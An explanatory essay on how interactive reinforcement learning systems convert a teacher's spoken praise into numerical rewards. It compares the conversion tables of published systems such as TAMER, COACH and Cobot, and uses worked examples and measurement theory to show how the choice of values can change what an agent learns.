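# Turning Verbal Praise into Numerical Reward When People Train Interactive Agents

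## How a teacher's words become a reward

A person can train a robot or a software program by watching it and telling it how well it is doing. Suppose a woman is teaching a small wheeled robot to drive to her. It turns towards her, and she says "good". The program that controls the robot learns from numbers, so it has to convert the remark into a number, such as 0.5, 1 or 10. When the robot then steers neatly around a chair, she says "marvellous", which needs another number, presumably a larger one. Both numbers come from the robot's designer, not the teacher. The designer may, for instance, have written a fixed conversion table that gives each word or phrase of feedback a value. Those values can affect what the robot learns, because the learning algorithm adds them up and compares the totals.

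### Reinforcement learning

The algorithm belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent (here, the robot or program being trained) learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which for the robot might be its position and heading relative to the teacher. It takes an action, such as turning left or rolling forward, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it learns by changing this policy to get more reward.

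More reward over the long run, that is. An action that earns nothing now may put the agent in a position to earn a good deal later, so the algorithm works with the return, the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward, which researchers call being myopic, while at 1 it gives distant rewards the same weight as immediate ones. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much. How quickly rewards lose value over time also depends on the length of a step, so even a high γ can discount steeply when steps are short. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) gives the example of a system with γ at 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds, in which a reward one second ahead kept only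 about 13 per cent of its value.

Tasks also differ in whether they end. An episodic task ends when the agent reaches a final state, which can be a success or a failure. A new episode then begins from a fresh starting position, and its rewards do not count towards actions in the previous one. A continuing task has no such boundary. A lesson that stops whenever the robot reaches the teacher is episodic, while following her around the house all afternoon is continuing. This distinction matters for praise because the agent's behaviour in an episodic task determines how many more steps there will be, and so how many more chances it has to collect a reward.

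In most textbook problems, a programmer writes the reward into the task, for example 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. A human teacher's goal is in her head, and the program has no access to it. Knox and Stone therefore separate the task objective, which is what the teacher wants, from the learning objective, which is what the algorithm tries to maximise. The designer chooses the learning objective, including the discount factor and whether to treat the task as episodic. An agent can do very well on the learning objective but badly on the task objective. In their example, which is close to the wheeled robot, a teacher rewards every action that fits the goal of coming to her and withholds reward from the rest, while the agent maximises the expected sum of future rewards. Knox and Stone warn that, although both choices are reasonable, in certain settings the combination will typically not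 produce a robot that does the job well.

### Praise among the forms of human feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback by what the teacher intends. She may evaluate the agent's behaviour, instruct it to do something else, or describe a fact or rule relevant to the task. She may also give feedback without intending to, as when she grimaces at a robot that is cleaning the wrong way. Praise, scolding, scores and button presses are all evaluative feedback. Praise is usually absolute, meaning that it judges one piece of behaviour rather than comparing two, and it is often unprompted.

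The same framework classes natural language as an implicit form of expression, even when it is deliberate praise such as "well done". This is because a program has to interpret the words before the learner can use them, whereas a slider or a button delivers a value that the learner can use directly. Metz and colleagues call the interpreting component a translation algorithm. It turns the raw utterance into a feedback value and a target, which is the stretch of behaviour the feedback is about. Their simplest example is a sentiment classifier, which labels text as negative, neutral or positive, with −1, 0 and +1 as the values.

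### The steps of the conversion

That one mapping bundles together several decisions, and the designer has more freedom in some than in others.

The program must first detect whether an utterance is evaluative feedback, since a teacher also says things like "good morning" and "left a bit". *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a study of people who taught a partner by sending messages during a game, uses a classifier to separate evaluative messages from descriptive and imperative ones. A teacher could use several kinds in one round, and a single remark can combine them, as "Good, now the other one" combines an evaluative half and an imperative half. A program may classify such remarks wrongly, because the correct classification depends on what the teacher was doing when she spoke, but the designer can choose how the program uses the imperative half.

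The next step is to determine the feedback's valence, meaning whether it is positive or negative. The words usually make this clear, but irony can reverse their meaning ("oh, brilliant", as the robot hits the table leg), and lukewarm remarks such as "okay" are hard to classify. Some designs use only valence. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) presented TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a system that accepts any signal a designer can convert to a number for approval or disapproval, including a spoken "yes" or "no". Even with only these two words, the designer has to decide how much each counts, since "no" might subtract as much reward as "yes" adds, or three times as much.

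With a richer vocabulary, the designer also has to assign each word an intensity, the strength of the approval or disapproval it expresses. Few English speakers would dispute that "marvellous" is stronger than "good", but the designer has to decide how much stronger. The designer could give "marvellous" twice the value of "good", ten times the value, or the same value if only the sign is wanted.

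The program must also determine which action the remark was about, since the robot may have moved on to another by the time the teacher speaks. Knox and Stone model the teacher's delay as a probability distribution and assume that each signal has a single target among the recent steps. The credit for a step is the probability that the teacher was reacting to it, which is the area under the delay curve between the step's start and end, counting back from the signal. The credits of all recent steps add up to 1. Nothing in the last 0.2 seconds receives credit, because they assume people cannot respond faster than that. In one of their tasks, the agent drove a simulated car out of a valley and acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they treated every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets a quarter,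 and each of the two before that gets three eighths. The learner averages the features of those steps, weighted by credit, and predicts the teacher's signal from the result. It then adjusts its model by the difference between the prediction and the actual signal.

The teachers in those experiments pressed keys, and a spoken phrase takes longer to produce, so a designer working with speech would probably want a different curve. The teacher had a particular movement in mind, but the word "good" does not identify it, so the designer has to assume which movement the teacher meant.

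Finally, the task may already have its own reward, such as a penalty for each collision. One option is to add the teacher's signal to it at each step, as did an earlier agent in a virtual kitchen that Knox and Stone describe. This is a form of reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to a task's own so that the agent learns faster. But the designer must then decide how many collisions one "good" makes up for, and nothing the teacher says helps settle that. TAMER avoids the question by leaving out the task's reward. It builds a model that predicts the teacher's signal for each state and action, and in its basic form it picks the action with the highest prediction. It also doesn't sum the signal over future steps, because in Knox and Stone's view an attentive teacher has already considered an action's long-term effects before she comments, so her signal is a direct label on the action.

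A teacher may say nothing for much of a lesson, but a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm expects a reward at every step. For silent steps, 0 is the obvious choice, but the right value depends on what the teacher's silence means. TAMER makes no update when there is no signal, because the teacher may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because the agent is good enough. Metz and colleagues point out that silence from someone who is free to comment can also count as tacit agreement. If a teacher rewards only correct moves, her silence means disapproval. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a review, notes that some teachers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes while others mostly punish, and that experimenters can change what a teacher's silence means through the instructions they give her.

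### Order without distances

Measurement theory has a standard way to describe the freedom over intensity. Suppose a teacher uses three words, "bad", "good" and "excellent", whose order is clear. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and he classified scales by which changes to the numbers leave the scale intact. An ordinal scale records only order, so its numbers can change in any way that preserves that order. His classic example is the hardness of minerals. On an ordinal scale, −1, 1 and 2 record the teacher's three words exactly as well as −1, 1 and 10 do, or 1, 2 and 3.

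On an interval scale, the distances between values have meaning too. The only acceptable changes are those of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive, which stretch or shrink the whole scale and shift it, as in converting Centigrade to Fahrenheit. The values −1, 1 and 2 are then equivalent to 10, 30 and 40, because the first gap is twice the second in both sets. They are no longer equivalent to −1, 1 and 10. The zero point is still a convention, so it makes no sense to call 20 degrees Centigrade twice as warm as 10. Only a ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, and only the size of its unit can be changed.

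Verbal praise gives a designer a more or less ordinal scale, but reinforcement learning adds and averages rewards, which requires more than a ranking. If "bad", "good" and "excellent" are scored −1, 1 and 2, two "goods" total more than one "excellent" and one "bad", but they total less if "excellent" is scored 10. Stevens made a similar point about statistics, that means computed on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that its steps are unequal. The zero point can also matter in episodic tasks, since adding the same amount to every reward adds more in total to a long episode than to a short one.

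Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely took means of ordinal data and that the results were often fruitful. A designer who uses a table to convert praise into numbers could make the same defense. A later philosophical paper, *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval*, argues that the division between the two kinds of scale is too coarse to guide practice. Praise may well fall between them. Many speakers would probably agree that the gap from "bad" to "good" is wider than the gap from "good" to "very good", even if they couldn't put a number on either.

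### What "arbitrary" means

The number assigned to a word of praise is only partly arbitrary. The teacher's words determine which words should earn a higher reward than others, but not how much higher, where zero falls, or what value silence should have.

The zero point is the easiest of these to overlook, because it seems obvious that "bad" belongs below zero and "good" above. But rewards are summed, and a reward of zero leaves the return unchanged, which has no equivalent in ordinary speech. A table that gives "good" a positive value may put a robot that is still on its way and still earning praise ahead of one that has arrived and earns nothing more, although nothing in the word "good" determines which should come out ahead.

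Although the choice of reward values is arbitrary in this sense, it can still matter. Converting Centigrade to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather, but changing the reward values may change the agent's policy, depending on the alteration and the task.

The number assigned to praise is arbitrary, which is different from being wrong. If a speech recogniser writes "could" where the teacher said "good", a recording will show the mistake. If she praises a turn towards the wrong door because a sofa blocked her view, she would recognise her mistake on a second look. Metz and colleagues list unreliable sensors, inaccurate translation and human mistakes as separate things that can spoil feedback. Better microphones and more careful teachers would reduce these errors, but the designer would still have to choose whether praise counts as 0.5, 1 or 10, even if the microphone were perfect and the teacher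 never made a mistake.

Differences in scale use, meaning how people use a rating scale, affect the conversion of praise into numbers more directly. One teacher says "fine" where another says "fantastic", and Metz and colleagues count such differences among the biases of human feedback. The same teacher may also shift over time. Knox and Stone conjectured, but had not tested, that people raise their standards as an agent improves, so that it must do better to earn the same response. A designer could in principle find out how teachers differ and whether their standards shift. Using a single conversion table for every teacher and every stage of training means assuming that neither matters.

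## The numbers that published systems give to words of praise

*Dynamic Reward Shaping* (Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda, 2010) has one of the most explicit conversion tables. The researchers trained a simulated robot by speaking to it in Spanish, with a vocabulary of about 250 words. Some were commands, and others were "qualifiers" that judged what the robot had just done or where it had got to. "Excelente" was worth +50, "bien" (good) +10, "mal" (bad) −10 and "terrible" −50. The highest value, +100, went to "objetivo" (goal), which is hardly praise, since it tells the robot that it has arrived.

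The program adds the value of the word to the reward that the task supplies at that moment:

R = R_task + R_user

If the teacher says nothing, R_user is 0 and the robot learns from the task's reward alone. This is reward shaping, except that the extra reward depends on when the teacher speaks and what she says. She may not praise the same move every time.

The group tested the method on four navigation tasks, with three repetitions of each. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with two versions that used the teacher's voice. In one, the teacher commented while the robot practised. In the other, she also talked it through the task beforehand, which gave it initial traces (recorded runs) to start from. Comments alone cut average learning time by 74 per cent, and comments with initial traces cut it by 82 per cent, although speech recognition introduced about 20 per cent noise.

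These large savings are evidence for spoken feedback but not for the values in the table, because the group tried no others. The robot might have learned just as fast, or faster, if "excelente" had counted 20, or the same as "bien".

In the master's thesis behind the study, *Instrucción de tareas a un robot con retroalimentación en línea proporcionada por voz*, Tenorio Gonzalez makes a stronger claim for the method, presenting spoken feedback as a kind of shaping that needs no prior knowledge and no function designed in advance. This is partly right, since nobody has to work out beforehand which positions in a room deserve a bonus. But somebody still has to set the size of the bonus beforehand, in the conversion table.

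### Praise against the task's own reward

Adding the two rewards together determines how much praise counts relative to the task reward. This is easiest to see in a later system from the same group, described in *Human Interaction for Effective Reinforcement Learning* by León, Tenorio and Morales. It used the same values for a robot arm that learned to pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. The task gave 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for moving out of the arm's working area and −1 for any other step. One "good" therefore cancels one departure from the working area or ten ordinary steps, and two "excellents" equal the reward for reaching the goal.

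The arm learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the combined reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.1, every estimate is still 0, and the arm makes an ordinary move. If the teacher says nothing, the estimate for that move falls to −0.1. If she says "good", it rises to 0.9, and if she says "excellent", it rises to 4.9. A single remark early in training can therefore outweigh many silent steps, and how many depends on the value the table gives that remark.

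León and colleagues sorted their qualifiers into five categories (goal, very good, good, bad and very bad) and gave the rest of the vocabulary similar values to the five listed words. They don't say why the steps are 10, 50 and 100. Some of the short phrases are also hard to tell apart in strength. In the English translation of the vocabulary, "not that way" appears beside "bad" and "not like that" beside "terrible". If each phrase had the same value as the word beside it, the arm's penalty for "not like that" was five times its penalty for "not that way", a difference that a teacher probably wouldn't have intended.

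In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Table Balancing Robot*, Jeon, Kim and Kang (2021) objected to fixed lists for a different reason, which was that a robot may struggle to learn from a remark that isn't on the list. They trained a small humanoid robot to lift a table with a person and keep it level. Google's speech recogniser transcribed the teacher's speech, and Google's sentiment analysis tool scored the text from −1 to 1. They used this score as the reward. "Well done" scored 0.8, "Fine" 0.6, "Try again" −0.5 and "That is not how you do it" −0.699. Nobody had to pick these numbers, but the group did have to decide that the scores would work as rewards without further scaling.

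In this system too, praise was large compared with the task's own reward, which was 0.5 for a level table, −0.3 for any other outcome and −0.5 for an action that the task didn't define. "Well done" raised the reward for a level table from 0.5 to 1.3. The teacher gave positive feedback when the table ended up level and negative feedback when it didn't, which the task's reward already recorded, so her remarks mostly made an existing signal bigger. The difference of 0.2 between "Well done" and "Fine" didn't make the signal more precise, because under that rule she gave both remarks for the same result.

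Jeon and colleagues also cite the Mexican table as an example of a fixed list, but misreport its value for "excellent" as +100 instead of +50. The error did not harm their own experiment. However, it makes "excellent" worth ten times as much as "good" rather than five, and a reader could not spot the mistake from the words alone.

### Feedback as the only reward

In other systems, such as TAMER, the task supplies no reward and the agent learns only from the teacher's signal. TAMER can take words such as "good" and "bad", but Knox and Stone had their teachers press one key for positive feedback and another for negative, and they report no numerical value for either key.

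They had little need to, since only the order of the agent's predictions affects which action it picks. In the simple linear version, the weights start at zero, so if every signal were ten times larger, every weight and prediction would be too, and the agent would choose the same actions. But changing the value of the positive key and not the negative one can change the order.

The relative size of two positive signals can also matter. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tried to use TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added up into one large signal. When they then showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded this once, it drove forward. TAMER had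 treated the single reward as new evidence of the value of staying, and its estimate fell below the one for driving. A teacher who said "excellent" during the first lesson and "good" during the second could cause the same problem.

The same paper introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that treats feedback as a comment on how an action compares with the agent's current behaviour. In the robot experiments, the trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to send +1 for praise, +4 for strong praise or −1 for criticism, with no signal for strong criticism. The program summed successive signals, so the trainer could also build up a larger number by repeating feedback.

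In COACH, feedback of +4 was four times as large as +1 and also applied to actions much further back in time, so the difference was more than that between "very good" and "good". COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, and applies the feedback to each action in proportion to how much of its record is left. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For +1 and −1, the trace was multiplied by 0.95 at each step, so an action from one second earlier counted for about a fifth as much as the latest one the signal applied to. For +4 the factor was 0.9999, and an action from two minutes earlier still counted for about 70 per cent as much. MacGlashan and colleagues report that each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, so a single +4 could strengthen almost everything the robot had done in the lesson.

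In one lesson, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave +4 to reinforce the whole sequence of turning, approaching and stopping. The closest spoken equivalent may be "that's it, you've done it", said at the end of a task, rather than a more enthusiastic word for one movement. The trainer was a co-author of the paper and could be expected to know what each signal did, but a member of the public would have to be told.

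For a separate experiment in which online participants trained a virtual dog, the same paper used a quite different scale for approval, a slider from −50 to 50. Its labels included praise and treats on one side, and scolding and a mild electric shock on the other.

Cobot, the oldest of these systems, came closest to learning from ordinary social behaviour. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes it as a program that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community whose members talked and acted things out by typing verbs. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could start a conversation about sport or politics, introduce two people, comment on the mood of the room, begin a popular word game called a roll call, or stay silent.

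Anyone present could respond with the commands "reward" and "punish", which sent a positive or a negative number. Cobot also learned from verbs that members already used with one another, such as "hug" for approval and "spank" for disapproval, but these counted for less. Neither this paper nor the shorter *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, gives the exact values. According to a footnote in the longer paper, the total for one action could be above or below 1 because the social verbs gave fractional amounts and repeated feedback was summed. This suggests that an explicit command was worth 1 and a hug a fraction of that.

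The paper doesn't explain why a hug should count for less than a command, and a hug is not obviously the weaker expression of approval. But members often used these verbs playfully, and they had been hugging Cobot for its chat long before it could learn from them. A low value makes sense if the designer doubted that a hug was meant as a verdict on Cobot's last action. The value would then reflect uncertainty about what the user meant, and would be a poor measure of how pleased she was. The Mexican table doesn't adjust for uncertainty, since a word has the same value however likely it is that the recogniser misheard it.

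Isbell and colleagues also kept a separate model for each user and combined the models of whoever was in the room. They did this partly because they expected a few people to do most of the training, which turned out to be true. Over five months, 254 people gave feedback on 3,171 actions, but 218 of them did so 20 times or fewer. Two of the most active trainers, whom the paper calls User M and User S, also differed in how much feedback they gave each time. Ignoring signs, User M's feedback totaled 607.63 over 594 occasions, an average of about 1.02, and User S's totaled 105.93 over 69, an average of about 1.54. In a single shared model, each of User S's responses would on average have had about 50% more influence than one of User M's.

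Cobot's learning worked for these two users. Its policy for User M chose roll calls 99 per cent of the time, and its policy for User S chose social commentary 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent if it had picked actions at random. Its policies for most other users stayed close to random, because they had given too little feedback or had no consistent preference. The average reward nevertheless fell over the five months. Users M and S gave less feedback as Cobot came to suit them, and the researchers concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success with human teachers.

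### The values side by side

The table compares the systems. The ratio is the value of strong praise divided by the value of ordinary praise, using each paper's examples.

| System | Strong praise | Ordinary praise | Criticism | Ratio | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues, simulated robot | "excelente" +50 | "bien" +10 | "mal" −10, "terrible" −50 | 5 | Yes |
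| León and colleagues, robot arm | "excellent" +50 | "good" +10 | "bad" −10, "terrible" −50 | 5 | 100, −10 or −1 |
| Jeon and colleagues, table balancing | "Well done" 0.8 | "Fine" 0.6 | "Try again" −0.5, "That is not how you do it" −0.699 | 1.3 | 0.5, −0.3 or −0.5 |
| MacGlashan and colleagues, COACH | +4, with a longer trace | +1 | −1 | 4 | None |
| Isbell and colleagues, Cobot | "reward" command, apparently 1 | "hug", a fraction | "punish" command, "spank" | Above 1, not stated | None |
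| Knox and Stone, TAMER | None | One key, value not stated | One key, value not stated | None | Not used |

The absolute values are not comparable, since the significance of 50 in one system or 0.8 in another depends on what other rewards the agent can receive. The ratio within each pair of signals is easier to compare and ranges from 1.3 to 5, though the pairs are only roughly alike ("Well done" is milder than "excellent", and a hug is not a word of praise). Part of the difference comes from the form of the scale. A sentiment score cannot exceed 1, so when "Fine" scores 0.6, no phrase can score twice as high.

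The Mexican table and the sentiment scores both correctly rank strong praise above ordinary praise, but the ratio between the two values can decide which of two routes scores higher. Suppose one route earns three ordinary remarks and another earns one strong remark. Without discounting or the task's own reward, the totals under the Mexican table are 30 and 50, so the route with the strong remark scores higher. With the sentiment scores, the totals are 1.8 and 0.8, so the route with three ordinary remarks scores higher.

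The designers explain many other choices, such as Cobot's separate models and the timing of feedback in COACH, but they say little about why they chose a particular gap between the values for ordinary and strong praise. The sentiment scores at least come from outside the design team, but the tool that produces them is a general-purpose one that was not made to set rewards.

### The case for a rough table

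There is a reasonable defence of simply picking round numbers. If the task has its own reward, that reward defines success, and the teacher's words only help the agent succeed sooner. A table that overvalues "excellent" might then waste some time without changing the result. León, Morales and colleagues make a similar argument in *Teaching a robot to perform task through imitation and on-line feedback*. They accept that spoken rewards will be noisy and sometimes contrary to the goal, but expect the robot to reach an adequate policy as long as the rewards are correct on average, a claim that rests on the 2010 paper.

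Their results with the robot arm fit this view. Reinforcement learning alone needed 16,169 seconds, about four and a half hours. Starting from a person's demonstration of the task reduced this to 11,357 seconds, and practice in simulation to 7,055. Adding spoken feedback cut the total to 3,562 seconds, about half the time needed with the other aids alone. This is a useful gain, but smaller than the full reduction from 16,169 seconds.

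Teachers' habits may also help when the numbers assigned to praise are doubtful. León and colleagues see a problem in teachers commenting often at first and only occasionally later. But the task's reward keeps arriving after the comments become rare, so further practice can correct estimates that the early remarks inflated.

The table-balancing experiments offer some support for this. Jeon and colleagues gave 100 spoken remarks over 20,000 training episodes, either all together early in training or ten at a time every 2,000 episodes. They trained the robot's neural network 30 times in each condition and counted how often it found the best policy. With Adam, a common method for adjusting a network's weights, it did so in 73 per cent of runs without feedback, 96 per cent with early feedback, and 60 per cent when the remarks were spread out. The researchers suspect that the later remarks disturbed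 a network that was already settling, but the drop from 73 to 60 per cent is only about four runs in 30 and could be chance. Early feedback also did better than none with each of three other methods, by 6 to 13 percentage points. The same converter supplied the values in both feedback conditions, so the timing of praise seems to have mattered a good deal for this task. Nobody varied the values here either, so how much they mattered is unknown.

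The defence is weaker where praise is frequent and large. León and colleagues list, among the advantages of spoken feedback, that a teacher can create new goals by persistently praising certain states. She could presumably also do this by accident, and her praise would then change the task that somebody else defined as well as speed up learning. With "good" at +10 and an ordinary step at −1, a teacher who often praises the agent along the way could do this quite easily.

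The argument also requires a task reward, which somebody has to program, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out. This is simple enough for a robot arm with a marked target, but much harder for a household robot whose owner has just decided that it should wait by the door and can teach it only by voice.

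## Which changes to the numbers change what the agent learns

A conversion table that sets "good" to 10 and "excellent" to 50 is one of infinitely many that rank the two words correctly. Some of the others would lead an agent to the same behaviour, and some would not. A designer can often work out on paper which tables lead to the same best policy, meaning the one with the highest expected return. It is harder to predict what an agent will have learned by the end of a lesson, because that also depends on how quickly it learns.

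### Multiplying every reward

The simplest change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number c. The return becomes

cr₁ + γcr₂ + γ²cr₃ + … = cG

so every policy's expected return changes by the same factor, and the best policy stays best. Values of 10, 50 and −10 for "good", "excellent" and "bad" are therefore equivalent to 1, 5 and −1. Course solutions from Stanford University use this to keep the numbers manageable. If every reward lies between 0 and a maximum R_max, multiplying them all by (1 − γ)/R_max keeps every expected return between 0 and 1 without changing which policy is best.

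When silence counts as 0 and the task has no reward of its own, every positive value for "good" leads to the same best policy if "good" is the only word the program recognises. If it also recognises "bad", only the ratio between the two values matters. A table that assigns values to k words has k − 1 independent ratios.

The multiplication has to apply to every reward the agent receives, though, including the task's own. For the robot arm of León and colleagues, an ordinary step gave a reward of −1 and "good" added 10, so an extra step that reliably drew a "good" gave a net reward of 9. If the designer divided the value of every word by 20 but left the task's reward unchanged, the same step would give −0.5, and a well-trained arm would skip it.

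### Changing the distances between words

Suppose a robot can reach its teacher by two routes. Route A takes three steps, and the teacher says "good" after each. Route B takes two. She says "excellent" after the first, a clever short cut, and "bad" after the second, when the robot clips the door frame. If g, e and b are the values of "good", "excellent" and "bad", the undiscounted totals are 3g and e + b, so route B is better when

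e + b > 3g

With the Mexican group's values of 10, 50 and −10, route B earns more reward than route A, 40 to 30. With 1, 4 and −1, the signal values in COACH, both routes earn 3 (ignoring COACH's longer trace for strong praise). With 1, 2 and −1, route A earns more, 3 to 1. The words are in the same order in all three tables, and the same ones are positive.

If "bad" is as far below zero as "good" is above it, the condition becomes e > 4g. Few English speakers could say whether "excellent" is more than four times as strong as "good".

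Discounting moves this threshold. Route A is then worth g(1 + γ + γ²) and route B is worth e + γb, so with b = −g, route B wins when

e/g > (1 + γ)²

Knox and Stone list a discount factor of 0.9 for both of the Mexican group's systems, the simulated robot and the arm. At 0.9 the threshold is 3.61, and under the second table route B wins by 3.1 to 2.71 instead of tying. With a discount factor of 0 the threshold is 1, so any table that puts "excellent" above "good" favours route B, because the agent considers only the first remark. A designer therefore also needs to know the discount factor to judge whether the gap between two words is too wide.

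### Adding the same amount to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the differences between the rewards for different words. In a continuing task, it raises every return by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). Every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

In an episodic task, the gain depends on how long the episode lasts. Without discounting, route A gains 3c and route B gains 2c, so route B stays ahead only while

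e + b − 3g > c

For the first table, the left side is 10, so adding more than 10 per step reverses the result. If the designer adds 11, the words are worth 21, 61 and 1, and route A has the higher total, 63 to 62. Subtraction can change the result in the other direction, from route A to route B. Subtracting 3 from each value in the third table gives −2, −1 and −4, and route B then has the higher total, −5 to −6.

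By Stevens's definition, the original and shifted tables are the same interval scale, so meaningful distances between words are not enough for an episodic task. The zero point must also be meaningful, because each word's value is in effect compared with the zero reward that follows finishing. In a continuing version of the example, the robot that took the shorter route would receive c while it waited for a third step, so the shift would add 3c to both routes.

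When adding a constant to every reward, a designer can easily overlook silence. Raising the value of every word by 11 but leaving silence at 0 gives the agent extra reward whenever the trainer speaks, which can change the best policy even in a continuing task.

### When one action can earn different words

Distances between words also matter when no episode is longer than another. Suppose each episode lasts a single step. One action always earns "good", while a bolder one earns "excellent" or "bad" with equal chance. The bold action is better on average when (e + b)/2 > g, or

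e + b > 2g

Adding a constant makes no difference here, since both actions gain the same amount. Changing the distances still does.

| "good", "excellent", "bad" | Route A | Route B | Better route | Safe action | Bold action, on average | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, −10 | 30 | 40 | B | 10 | 20 | Bold |
| 1, 4, −1 | 3 | 3 | Tie | 1 | 1.5 | Bold |
| 1, 2, −1 | 3 | 1 | A | 1 | 0.5 | Safe |

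If the bold action earns "excellent" with probability p instead of one half, it is worth choosing when

p > (g − b)/(e − b)

The break-even probability is one third for the first table, two fifths for the second and two thirds for the third. So under the Mexican values, an agent should accept an almost two-in-three chance of "bad" to get a slightly better than one-in-three chance of "excellent". The designer cannot tell from a teacher's choice of words whether she wants her robot to take such risks near a glass table.

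### What a ranking leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied the general problem behind these examples in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They asked how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward function, even when the supply of data is unlimited. Usually several reward functions fit the data equally well. This ambiguity is harmless unless those functions lead to different best policies.

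Skalse and colleagues point out that changing the rewards while keeping their order and leaving zero at zero does not always preserve the best policy. An example of such a change is replacing 10, 50 and −10 with 1, 2 and −1, with silence at 0 throughout. Error-free comparisons between whole stretches of behaviour may also not be enough to identify the best policy in environments where chance plays a part, because they reveal only order. A teacher who comments on single steps provides even less information, since she never says whether three "goods" beat an "excellent" and a "bad".

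Choices between gambles are more informative. If the teacher could state consistent preferences between a guaranteed "good" and various chances of "excellent" and "bad", her answers would determine the relative distances between the three words. Utility theory, the economists' mathematical account of rational choice, derives a numerical scale from preferences in this way.

Inconsistent choices can also reveal distances, which is more surprising. Skalse and colleagues analyse a common model in which a person compares two stretches of behaviour and errs more often when their returns are close. The probability that she prefers the second is

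P = exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and β sets how consistent she is. If β is 1, preferring the second 73 per cent of the time implies a difference of 1 and preferring it 88 per cent of the time implies a difference of 2. Perfectly consistent choices would show only which was better. But the distances here come from the assumed form of her errors, and Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on that form.

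They also show that an ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can become harmful in another. For example, a robot's turn might leave it facing its teacher half the time and the wall otherwise. Rewards of 50 and −10 for the two outcomes average 20, so for choosing actions they are equivalent to a flat 20 for turning. If better wheels leave the robot facing her nine times in ten, the averages become 44 and 20. The fact that two reward tables produce the same behaviour in one task is therefore weak evidence that they will do so in the next.

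### The same problem in happiness surveys

Economists have debated a similar problem with happiness surveys, which often ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Researchers then use the answers to compare the average happiness of two groups. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) concludes that the answers can support this comparison only under strong conditions that are unlikely ever to hold.

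Suppose everyone in one group is "pretty happy", while the other group is split evenly between "very happy" and "not too happy". This comparison has the same structure as the choice between the safe and the bold action. If the answers score 1, 2 and 3, both groups average 2. Raising the top score to 10 makes the split group's average higher than the other's, and lowering it to 2.5 makes it lower.

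One group comes out at least as happy as another on every scoring that respects the order if, and only if, it has at least as large a share of people above every possible cut-off. The same rule holds for praise, so an action that earns "excellent" more often and "bad" less often than another is better under every table. But Bond and Lang found that, in the distributions of happiness that large surveys imply, the curves for two groups almost always cross, so some order-preserving change to the scores reverses the ranking.

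The standard statistical remedy is to assume that happiness follows a bell curve within each group and to estimate where the boundaries between answers fall. This supplies the missing distances, but only by assumption. Suppose x is happiness on the bell-curve scale, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and someone proposes e^(kx) as the true scale, where k is positive. This preserves the order, and the new average is

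exp(kμ + k²σ²/2)

On the scale e^(kx), the group with the wider spread comes out ahead if k is large enough. If that group was already ahead, the scale −e^(−kx) reverses the order. These scales cannot reverse the order only when the two groups have exactly equal spread. Bond and Lang used transformations they considered plausible to reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the Easterlin paradox, the finding that countries do not seem to grow happier as they grow richer.

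In slides for a 2015 talk, Bond and Lang stressed that the difficulty remains even if everyone reports happiness in the same way. Bond also told Purdue University (2019) that feelings within one answer category can differ in intensity in ways the surveys cannot measure. Similarly, "good" presumably covers a range of turns, from passable to very neat.

A happiness researcher can reply that some of the transformations are far-fetched, though the question is still disputed. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* cites Bond and Lang's paper as a prominent recent example of scepticism about such data. That reply is less help to someone designing a conversion table. Published systems reward strong praise between 1.3 and 5 times as much as ordinary praise, and the answers in the two examples above change at ratios of 4 and 3, both within that range.

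### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add a bonus that helps the agent learn without changing what it should finally do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that is always safe in this sense. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

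F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

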